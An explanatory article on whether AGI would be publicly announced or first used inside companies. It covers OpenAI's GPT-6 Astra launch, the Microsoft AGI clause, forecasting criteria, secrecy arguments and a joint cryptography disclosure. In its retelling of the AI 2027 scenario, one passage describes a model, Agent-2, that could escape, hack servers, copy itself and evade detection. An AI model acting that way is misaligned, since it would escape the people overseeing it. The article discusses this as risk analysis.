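# Will AGI be announced when it is achieved, or used inside companies first?

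## What would count as announcing AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say they aim to build it. A company that succeeded could sell the system immediately, or it could first have its own staff use it to write code, run experiments and design the next model, and tell the public later. A company does this in AI 2027, a widely read scenario from 2025. People have argued for years about which is more likely. The argument is partly about wording, because "AGI has been achieved" and "AGI has been announced" can each refer to several events, which can happen months apart.

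It helps to separate five events. A system exists once training has produced something able to do the work, even if nobody has tested it. Internal deployment begins when the company that built the system starts using it. Disclosure happens when outsiders learn that the system exists and what it can do. Release gives some or all of the company's customers, or other outsiders, access to it. Somebody may also call the system AGI, which doesn't depend on the other four events because a company can misapply the term or avoid using it even when it fits.

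Differing definitions also make it harder to say what would count as announcing AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company has also described it more loosely as systems that are generally smarter than humans. A system could easily meet one definition but not the other. Much paid work requires hands, or years of knowing the same colleagues and customers, so a system could be smarter than the people who do that work and still be unable to replace them.

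### GPT-6 Astra and "the AGI era"

The nearest thing to an announcement so far came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said at the press briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He was vaguer about whether Astra was that system: "I think it might be about this model." *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) treats "I think we're there" as the key line. Brockman also invited readers to decide for themselves.

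Someone then asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the exchange from the trade site The New Stack and takes it as proof that AGI has become a marketing term. It seems fairest to say that OpenAI's president announced AGI that day as a private opinion, at a product launch, but would not announce it for the company.

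The release was also partial. Organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access got Astra first, and Fried reported that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would get it within days. OpenAI had already slowed the launch to add safety tests, and it reserved the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. So when Brockman left the verdict to users, most of them did not have the model yet, and the version they were about to get lacked some of the full model's abilities.

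Astra was also not OpenAI's best model. On 8 September the company disclosed that an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), that effort began on 1 September, two days before the Astra launch. The public debate that week was about Astra, but an insider judging whether OpenAI had reached AGI would naturally have looked at the stronger model.

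### Results without the model

OpenAI disclosed the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof without letting outsiders use it. The company told reporters how the model compared with Astra, and said that the run used roughly 10,000 agents (copies of the model working on parts of the task) and cost "millions of dollars". These figures also make it less clear what it means for a system to "exist". If a model can solve a famous problem only when 10,000 copies work on it, few customers could reproduce the result even with the same model, and its maker may not know the model has this ability until after paying for such a run.

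Anthropic had made a similar disclosure a month earlier, about the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 is that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. If true, it would tightly limit how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. In *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on 10 August, Anthropic reported that "an unreleased research version of Claude" had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. It did not expect the same techniques to prove the whole hypothesis.

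Three months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof by working with Claude. He reached it late on Sunday 15 November 2026 and messaged the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about announcing it, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading that Thursday, and Alpöge published on the Friday. He called the timing "horrible" but said he could not bear to wait longer, according to Bloomberg's report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). His note describes the timing, which he had discussed with the company's leadership, as "subject to a constraint to respect", a phrase that Torres (2026) highlights in *No. 035*, a dated guide to the episode. Alpöge rejected the cynical reading of it.

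The wait was only five days, but an employee with a historic result asked the company before telling anyone outside, and the public learned of the result when he and the company were ready. The case is also less clear than the August one because the Associated Press referred only to "Claude" without naming a version, so its readers could not tell whether the model that had helped was one they could use themselves.

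Outsiders could check the proof without access to Claude. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that tests every step of a mathematical argument against a fixed set of logical rules. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the checks over the first two days. Volunteers compiled the whole archive without errors and searched it for placeholders and hidden assumptions. Lean's own checker and four independently written checkers accepted every module. On 21 November the Lean community and the maintainers of its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof.

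A claim to have built AGI can't be checked the way a proof can, because it is about how a system would do on thousands of different jobs, most of which no one has yet tried it on. A single result, however great, doesn't settle that. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, accepts the proof but denies that it means AGI, arguing that an AGI would not have needed a gifted mathematician to steer it for months. Alpöge did supply the starting idea and choose the setting in which to pursue it, but he also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Both accounts can be true, and the Lean code does not show how to divide the credit. Marcus's argument is also limited, because a human mathematician who needed a colleague's guidance to prove the Riemann hypothesis would still count as generally intelligent.

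Even basic facts in a disclosure can be wrong when they rest on one person's word. Alpöge wrote in his note that the written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the number. On the Monday he admitted the number was a joke, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

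### When the word had a price

Brockman's aside about a "contractual trigger" referred to an agreement with Microsoft under which, for several years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI declared AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and many billions more later. In return it got a licence to OpenAI's technology. The licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had achieved it. A declaration would have left Microsoft with the models it already had and no right to the most valuable thing OpenAI might ever make.

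Being able to declare AGI therefore gave OpenAI bargaining power over Microsoft, which benefited from every year that passed without a declaration. The threat to declare was awkward to use while OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and data centres. Building AGI and keeping it secret would have changed nothing in the contract, so the contract gave OpenAI a commercial reason to announce AGI, perhaps too early.

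In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a financial test for AGI. It would count as achieved once OpenAI had systems capable of generating the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit has little to do with intelligence, so a system could outperform every living scientist and still fail the test if it had no market, while an unremarkable but very popular product might pass. The test suited Microsoft because OpenAI was losing money at the time, and OpenAI's board could no longer cut off Microsoft's access just because a new model impressed it.

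OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI converted its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration, so neither company could settle the matter alone. A declaration would also have smaller consequences than before, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. The panel's confirmation would still end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's interface for developers, and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. OpenAI therefore still had an interest in AGI being confirmed, while Microsoft had an interest in preventing it.

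Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft's research rights covered models that OpenAI intended only for internal deployment. On paper at least, Microsoft therefore had a way to learn of an AGI that OpenAI was using in secret. It would lose those rights on the day the panel confirmed AGI.

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced another restructuring, which removed the AGI trigger. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run to 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of technological progress. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Siegler described the trade as Microsoft getting rid of the clause while OpenAI regained some independence.

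That is probably why Brockman could be so relaxed four months later. If he had told reporters "I think we're there" in the winter, lawyers on both sides would have had to ask whether that counted as a declaration and whether a panel should meet. In September, the remark carried no contractual risk and brought publicity. Dropping the clause removed OpenAI's motive to declare AGI early and Microsoft's motive to deny it, which should make both companies' statements about AGI a little more believable. It also removed the only panel of outside experts whose job would have been to check a declaration.

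### What forecasters are predicting

People who bet on AGI or forecast it need definite criteria, because somebody has to settle the question. The best-known attempt is *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) on Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast dates and probabilities. Commentators often cite the answer as the date of AGI, though the question is about a public announcement. In mid-March 2026 the forecast was September 2032, with about 1,800 forecasters, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki.

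The Metaculus question requires a single unified system to withstand two hours of questioning, in text, images and sound, by judges trying to expose it as a machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, given suitable robot arms, and score highly on broad tests of knowledge and programming. Metaculus also runs an easier question about a "weakly general" system, whose tests include a less demanding conversation, working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to in a set of sentences, and the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

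The two questions have the same rules on secrecy. Either can be settled by a public demonstration or by a confident, credible statement from the developers that an existing system meets the criteria. Otherwise, the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. The recorded date is the first day anyone publicly described the system and its capabilities, in a talk, press release or paper, even if the judges decide much later. A secret system therefore doesn't count until it is publicly described, and the date would not move back if its developer then said that staff had been using it for a year.

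Under these rules, a remark like Brockman's settles very little, since "I think we're there" does not show whether the system can pass the Turing test or build the model Ferrari. A company might also have a system that does nearly all office and laboratory work but never test it on the model car.

On Manifold, a prediction market where users trade mostly in play money, *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the harder Metaculus question and its rules. Another Manifold question, *Will it be public knowledge by EOY 2025*, uses a different test. It grew out of a rumour in September 2023, when an anonymous account posted that AGI "has been achieved internally" and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the phrase on Reddit before saying that he was joking. The question asked whether it would become public before 2026 that a major lab had believed it had AGI before October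 2023. At one point before the deadline, traders put the chance at 5%. A secret system could count under this test, but only if the lab's belief became public in time, and the belief could be mistaken. When one trader asked whose belief mattered, the suggested answer was the leadership's.

In response to the same rumour, The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally* proposed that forecasters stop predicting when AGI will be achieved. The essay argues that they should instead predict when a sufficiently influential person with strong enough evidence will first claim it, because people act on what they believe and outsiders will be unable to check. Its own predictions were partly right. The claim came from the top of OpenAI, but the essay expected Altman to make it, and Brockman did. The essay also expected a firm corporate statement backed by a technical report, and saw no benefit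 to OpenAI in a modest "we think". Brockman chose the modest version, and Astra went on sale within days, so outsiders could test much of the claim themselves.

An invented example shows how far these questions diverge. Suppose a company finishes a system in March that meets every Metaculus criterion. Its staff start using it in April. A newspaper learns of it in May, the company publishes a full description in July, customers get access in September, and the chief executive first calls it AGI the following January.

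| What the question asks for | Date on record |
|---|---|
| A qualifying system exists | March |
| The system is "publicly known of" (the wording of a 2022 forecasting tournament) | May, if the judges trust the leak |
| The system is "publicly announced" (Metaculus) | July |
| Outsiders can use it | September |
| An authority first claims AGI (The Algorithmic Bridge) | January |

Suppose an AGI system exists in March and is announced in July. "July" would be the correct answer on Metaculus, but a reader who took it as the month AGI came into existence would be four months late, and in June would have wrongly said that AGI had not arrived. Forecasters can estimate when AGI will first exist by subtracting the expected lag from the predicted announcement date.

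A four-month delay in announcing AGI hardly affects a forecast of 2032, but it matters more when estimating whether AGI exists today. Suppose the chance that some company completes a qualifying system is 2% in any given month, and that companies always wait four months before describing it. Then the lack of an announcement so far rules out only systems that are more than four months old. The chance that one exists already is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. If companies wait a year, it is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. The lack of an announcement is therefore much weaker evidence that AGI doesn't exist for a forecaster who expects long secrecy.

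The Riemann proof is a small real example. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Metaculus forecast for a proof stood at about 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement, and had been in the 2040s as late as July. Alpöge's own timeline ends on 16 November, so for the last few days people were forecasting something that had already happened. Five days of silence cannot explain all of a nine-year error. Most forecasters had misjudged the technology, and Mowshowitz points out that many had not updated their numbers recently. He also describes how Claude itself gave a proof within a 40-day window a 0.05% chance and, on reviewing the mistake, said its worst failure was not treating the question as a hint that the proof might already exist.

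Metaculus's date could also come too early, because a system might pass all the tests on the list and still be too rigid to count as AGI. A handful of traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance of this at 76%, and the market's creator is the sole judge of the outcome. The lag from secrecy would make the date later, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to be the same size.

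## The case that AGI will be kept inside first

People who expect a long lag between achieving AGI and announcing it reason mostly from what a company would gain by waiting. The first company with AGI could use it as a huge, fast research staff that none of its rivals had. It could sell access to everyone, including those rivals, or keep the AGI secret and use all of its capacity to develop the next model.

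### Secrecy and an announcement in one story

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, works through this choice month by month. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and builds its models mainly to speed up AI research. By early 2026, its staff use a model called Agent-1 to improve their algorithms 50% faster than they could without AI. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 only after rivals' public models have caught up with its previous model.

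In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2 in January 2027 that triples the pace of algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, but it also wants to concentrate on its own research. Only the team that built Agent-2, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials and many Chinese spies know what it can do, and China steals the model in February.

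*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds a model called Agent-3 that automates coding in March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed. The President sees an early version. Britain's AI safety institute doesn't, because OpenBrain had promised to share models only before "deployment", which it defined as release to outside customers.

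In July, rivals release models that come close to the coder OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper. So the best-known story about secret AGI also includes an announcement, but it comes four months after Agent-3 took over the coding, and customers get only the smaller model. By September the company is secretly using Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, while the public is still getting used to Agent-3-mini.

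In this story, competition determines when OpenBrain makes its announcement. OpenBrain would have had little reason to speak in July if its rivals had been two years behind, and it could hardly have kept quiet since January if they had been only two weeks behind. How much secrecy to expect therefore depends a lot on how far ahead the leading company is.

In July 2025 the authors made their median forecast for a superhuman coder a year and a half later, but still treated 2027 as a serious possibility. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The argument for secrecy is about what a company does once it has the system, so a later date does not by itself weaken it.

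### Why leaders might stay silent

Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, set out his reasoning separately in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defined AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that a new frontier capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to try to keep AGI secret for longer, and to use the time to build still more powerful systems.

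Kokotajlo argues that AI company leaders would keep AGI secret because they would fear a public backlash and expect rivals to race harder once they knew what was possible. Privately, they might also fear being shut down. He compares them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid their work on the first atomic bombs from Congress partly because lawmakers might have cut off the money.

Secrets usually leak because many people know them. Kokotajlo thinks AGI would make leaks less likely, because a company that has automated most of its research needs to tell fewer people. He still expects the company to tell the White House, because the President might stop the project if he learned of it from a whistleblower. If the company had already briefed him and asked for help keeping the technology from China, he would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. Kokotajlo says he could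 be wrong about all this if training AGI turns out to be hard to conceal, for example because the model has to learn from millions of conversations with customers.

By late 2026 some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had a different reason for keeping models inside, which was safety. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described models far more powerful than anything on sale. She reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and that people at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI told her it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills's sources are anonymous and described a debate, so her report doesn't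 establish that either company has chosen permanent secrecy. It does suggest that a company could end up keeping its models secret out of caution, without any plan to deceive.

Kokotajlo predicts secrecy but opposes it. He used to think openness about AGI was bad for humanity because it would start a race that the least careful or most aggressive competitor would win. He now thinks the race is happening anyway, and that rivals will go about as fast as they can whatever a company announces. He had also hoped that good people would get to AGI first, but came to doubt that even they could be trusted with so much power. He now wants companies to report their internal capabilities publicly. If he is right about rivals, one of the fears he attributes to company leaders, that an announcement would make rivals speed up, is largely mistaken, though leaders could still act on it.

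### The cost of releasing a model

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that ordinary incentives are enough to widen the gap between a company's internal and public models, even if the company isn't afraid of anyone. Before a release, staff have to build filters against misuse, design an interface, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and the press. They also have to train the model in skills that customers want but AI research doesn't need, such as designing slides. All this takes effort away from the next model. The faster research goes, the more progress a company gives up for every week it spends on a release.

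Patel also expects releases to become more politically damaging. He thinks AI is a year or two from fully automating some white-collar jobs. After that, each new model would threaten another group of workers, and a company might prefer to keep improving its models without releasing them. Meanwhile, the benefit of a release shrinks, because the first company to reach superintelligence can expect to earn far more than it would from a little extra use of its current models.

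As evidence, he cites a leaked letter to the investors of Situational Awareness, a fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher. According to the letter's estimates, quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all use of its model Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. More than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and that internal use. The investor behind these estimates has an interest in the answer, because the letter backs Anthropic, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026).

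If a third of Claude's use is internal, the other two-thirds comes from outside customers, whose payments help fund the research. This gives companies a reason to continue releasing their models. Patel expects that companies will eventually be able to keep improving their models without serving users. His conclusion depends heavily on that, but the letter's figures don't show when it will happen.

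### Why a constant delay becomes a bigger gap

Even if a company always releases its models four months after it starts using them, outsiders can fall further behind, because the company makes more progress in those four months as AI speeds up its research. *AI 2027* attributes about half of normal progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. AIs doing research speed up only the algorithmic half, so if they make algorithmic research *m* times as fast, overall progress is (*m* + 1)/2 times as fast as it would be without AI.

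| Speed of algorithmic research | When *AI 2027* has it | Overall speed | Progress in a four-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | No AI help | 1× | 4 ordinary months |
| 1.5× | Early 2026 | 1.25× | 5 ordinary months |
| 3× | January 2027 | 2× | 8 ordinary months |
| 10× | June 2027 | 5.5× | 22 ordinary months |

In the last row, the company has kept to its schedule, but its customers are nearly two years behind, measured at the ordinary pace of progress. To keep that gap to four months, it would have to release each model within about three weeks. That leaves very little time for safety testing, so careful testing and a small gap would be hard to combine.

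This arithmetic is rough, because the even split between algorithms and computing power is an estimate and research wouldn't stay at one speed for four months. Diminishing returns would also set in. The scenario projects that very fast research would hit hard limits within weeks or months. Insiders' progress would then slow, and the public would catch up if the release delay stayed constant. The gap would be widest when having the stronger model mattered most.

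### Locking down the labs

In his June 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner argued for secrecy on national-security grounds. He thought it plausible that by 2027 models could do the work of AI researchers. A company could then run a vast number of copies and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. This would lead to superintelligence, and the first country to have it could gain a decisive military advantage.

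Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would help with safety, because a country well ahead of its rivals could spend some months checking its systems before going further, while one only weeks ahead probably wouldn't dare to. If rivals stole the technology, the country would lose both its lead and the time for those checks. He therefore wanted the labs to protect their models' weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and the research ideas that employees carry in their heads. He doubted that any start-up could hold off a determined foreign state. He forecast that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028, probably through close contracts with the companies, with the core researchers working in secure facilities.

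Much of what Aschenbrenner predicted has happened. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes Stephen Witt, who wrote in The New Yorker that "all this has occurred", referring to spending on AI infrastructure that rivals the American defence budget, Chinese spies targeting AI companies, struggling software firms, and AI that outperforms people with doctorates at intellectual tasks.

The government has not started anything like a Manhattan Project for AGI. In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", but Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) describes it as a task force that will consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations.

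However, the state has moved closer to the labs in less visible ways. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. The administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", but notes that the companies still secure and police themselves. On this account, Aschenbrenner was right that the security services would become involved but has so far been wrong about who would run the work, though his deadline has not passed.

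Releasing a model lets rivals copy some of its abilities without stealing its weights. Any customer can collect the model's answers and use them to train a weaker model, a method called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. A company can keep those answers from rivals by using the model only internally. The military argument against release is similar. In *AI 2027*, defence officials value the AI model Agent-2 because thousands of copies could search for weaknesses faster than an enemy could repair them, and a public release would give the enemy much the same tool.

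China also has restrictions, but they fall short of secrecy. Since 2020 its list of controlled exports has included recommendation algorithms, which pick what each user of an app sees, so a company needs the government's permission to sell them abroad. Some Chinese developers also keep their models' weights private, as Alibaba did when it launched Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025. Outsiders can't run or inspect a copy of such a model, but they know it exists and can see what it does. Other developers publish their weights, including Moonshot, which released those of its model Kimi K2 in July 2025. These cases don't suggest a national policy of holding back the best systems.

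### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). By then, the companies and the American government had kept the findings secret for months. The companies had "promptly" told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

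VandeHei dates the private conversations to the summer, so the secret would have been kept for between ten weeks and five months. By his account, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause that work, partly because it feared China would steal it. It is unclear whether they all did. The public first heard on 2 December, when the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had "disclosed discoveries" affecting some cryptography in use.

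This fits Kokotajlo's prediction in one important respect, because the government knew first and helped decide when everyone else would find out. Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding their "exact discovery timelines", so outsiders can't work out how long the delay was.

There is a good argument for withholding the methods, because publishing them would have helped attackers while banks and websites were still using the weak algorithms. But the details of an encryption flaw do much less harm once people have switched to something better, so the secrecy can end then. AGI has no comparable point at which disclosure becomes safe, and a company that waited for one might wait indefinitely.

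Secrecy caused problems here too. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, written the day before the companies' statement, describes security experts piecing together rumours. The head of the internet company Cloudflare said it had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that both main kinds of web encryption were affected. One engineer tried to infer the weak algorithm from the NSA's guidance. The cryptographers who knew the answer were, as Soghoian understood it, sworn to secrecy. He feared that people would panic and rush to replace encryption, which could itself knock important systems offline. In their statement the next day, the companies did not name the affected algorithms.

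### Spies and saboteurs

National-security arguments for secrecy depend on it working against foreign governments. Kokotajlo points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. Harry Truman learned the details only after becoming president in April 1945, by which time Soviet sources inside the Los Alamos laboratory had been passing on information for months. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, China has Agent-2 in February, five months before Americans hear that OpenBrain has achieved AGI.

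Still, the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, four years after the United States, so a secret may be worth keeping even if it leaks. The objection is strongest against hiding a system's existence, since spies are likely to discover it and an announcement would tell them little more. It is weaker against hiding weights and methods, because a rival without them has to redo the work. In the cryptography disclosure, the companies eventually made roughly this distinction, admitting that the weaknesses existed but keeping the methods secret.

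In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state has reason to act first if it sees a rival about to gain control of superintelligence. The rival may succeed and dominate it, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. The threatened state could hack the rival's training runs or, at the extreme, attack its data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. On this view, a Manhattan Project for AGI would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, and its data centres would be too large to hide.

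Sabotage is a threat only if a rival finds out in time and can do real damage. In *AI 2027*, the United States launches cyberattacks on China's leading AI company after China steals Agent-2, but the attacks achieve little because China has already cut its main data centre off from outside networks. A company using a new model on existing servers would also be harder to notice than a new government complex in the desert. But secrecy may lead a rival to assume the worst, and it makes reassuring them harder if the system is less powerful than they fear.

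## The case for early release, and how long companies have waited

The opposite prediction is that a company would release AGI soon after building it, much as companies have done with earlier models. Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases successively stronger models so that society can adapt and people can find faults early.

Sam Altman made the case for early release in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. He argued that developers have to learn from real use because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It is better to learn from weaker systems than to have "one shot to get it right" with a very powerful one. People and governments also need time to try the systems, decide what they want from them and write rules. He added that wide access spreads power and brings in new ideas. A company that kept AGI internal for a year would give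 up the early lessons and leave everyone else to adjust suddenly.

In the same essay, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if releases began to do more harm than good, for instance by empowering malicious actors, disrupting the economy or speeding up an unsafe race. He gave no threshold, and all three harms become more likely as systems approach AGI, so the policy is a weaker guide to what OpenAI would do with AGI than to what it did with chatbots. Within days, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out this problem in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), comparing the essay to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

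For a while OpenAI moved further towards release. In 2025 it described its 2019 decision to withhold the language model GPT-2 as "outsized caution", which it blamed on having imagined AGI as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagreed. According to The Decoder, he thought the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. If he is right, iterative deployment has always allowed for delays of many months. In November 2025, OpenAI observed in *AI progress and recommendations* that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, so releasing models had not been enough to show people what the models could do.

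By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was mostly giving more reasons to wait. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation, called a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Several senior managers would review the safety case and each could veto the run, according to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. They said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable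 models in September "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

These rules affect secrecy differently. A veto over training delays internal use and release alike. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and adds protection against large-scale misuse at the external stage. If that protection takes longer to build for each stronger model, OpenAI's staff will have each new model for longer before customers get it.

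### Rivals, revenue and leaks

Competition gives companies a commercial reason to release models early, whatever their principles. Fried noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models in the same week that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. When competitors are this close, a company that holds back its best model has to sell its second-best while rivals sell something better. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also defend competition on principle, as a check on concentrated power. The commercial pressure to release weakens if one company gets far ahead, as in *AI 2027*.

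Internal use is also expensive. By mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and by October $2,400, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI's own costs are lower, but the same chips could have been serving paying customers. Heavier internal use therefore makes a company more dependent on the customers who help pay for its research.

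Investors could pay instead, perhaps on the basis of a description rather than a product. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes an analyst who noticed that the latest very large seed rounds had gone to start-ups working on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. It also quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who saw "some marketing" alongside sincere belief in Anthropic's account of its own progress. The need for capital is therefore a better reason to expect companies to disclose AGI than to expect them to release it.

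Leaks also give companies a reason to disclose, since a company that expects one may prefer to announce its model first. In late March 2026 Fortune found a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, then Anthropic's strongest model, in files the company had left unsecured online, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model. Daniel Kokotajlo's reply, that automated research lets a company tell fewer people, doesn't describe late 2026 very well. The people OpenAI still relied on in its research knew roughly what the models could do. They set research priorities and judged results, and over the preceding six months more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

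### A company founded to release nothing

Safe Superintelligence tested the claim that a lab needs products. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to sell nothing before their first product, safe superintelligence, so that product cycles and short-term commercial pressure would not interfere with the work. OpenAI, by contrast, counted on learning from contact with the market.

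Investors gave the company $1 billion in September 2024 and about $2 billion more the next spring, when it still had nothing to sell. That is a serious counterexample to the argument from capital, though $3 billion is a small sum for building frontier models. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI, and at roughly $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost about that much. A famous founder can raise enough to do research in private, but competing with the largest training runs probably takes customers, or a parent company that has them.

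Sutskever softened his position in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said he now placed more importance on deploying AI incrementally and in advance, because powerful AI is hard to imagine and people need to see it. He also said his company might change its plan if superintelligence took a long time to arrive, though he still saw the attraction of staying out of the commercial race. Sutskever, the best-known advocate of going straight to superintelligence, had partly accepted Altman's 2023 argument about a year before OpenAI began to emphasise that argument's limits.

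### Anthropic's changing view of internal use

Anthropic at first treated internal use as the cautious option. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. ChatGPT came out that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after competitors had made holding it back less useful. It said the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

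In April 2026 Anthropic had a different reason for holding back Claude Mythos Preview, which was very good at finding security flaws. According to Tom's Hardware, the company called the model too powerful for public release. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. Fixing them then became the bottleneck, which makes quite a strong case for a staged release.

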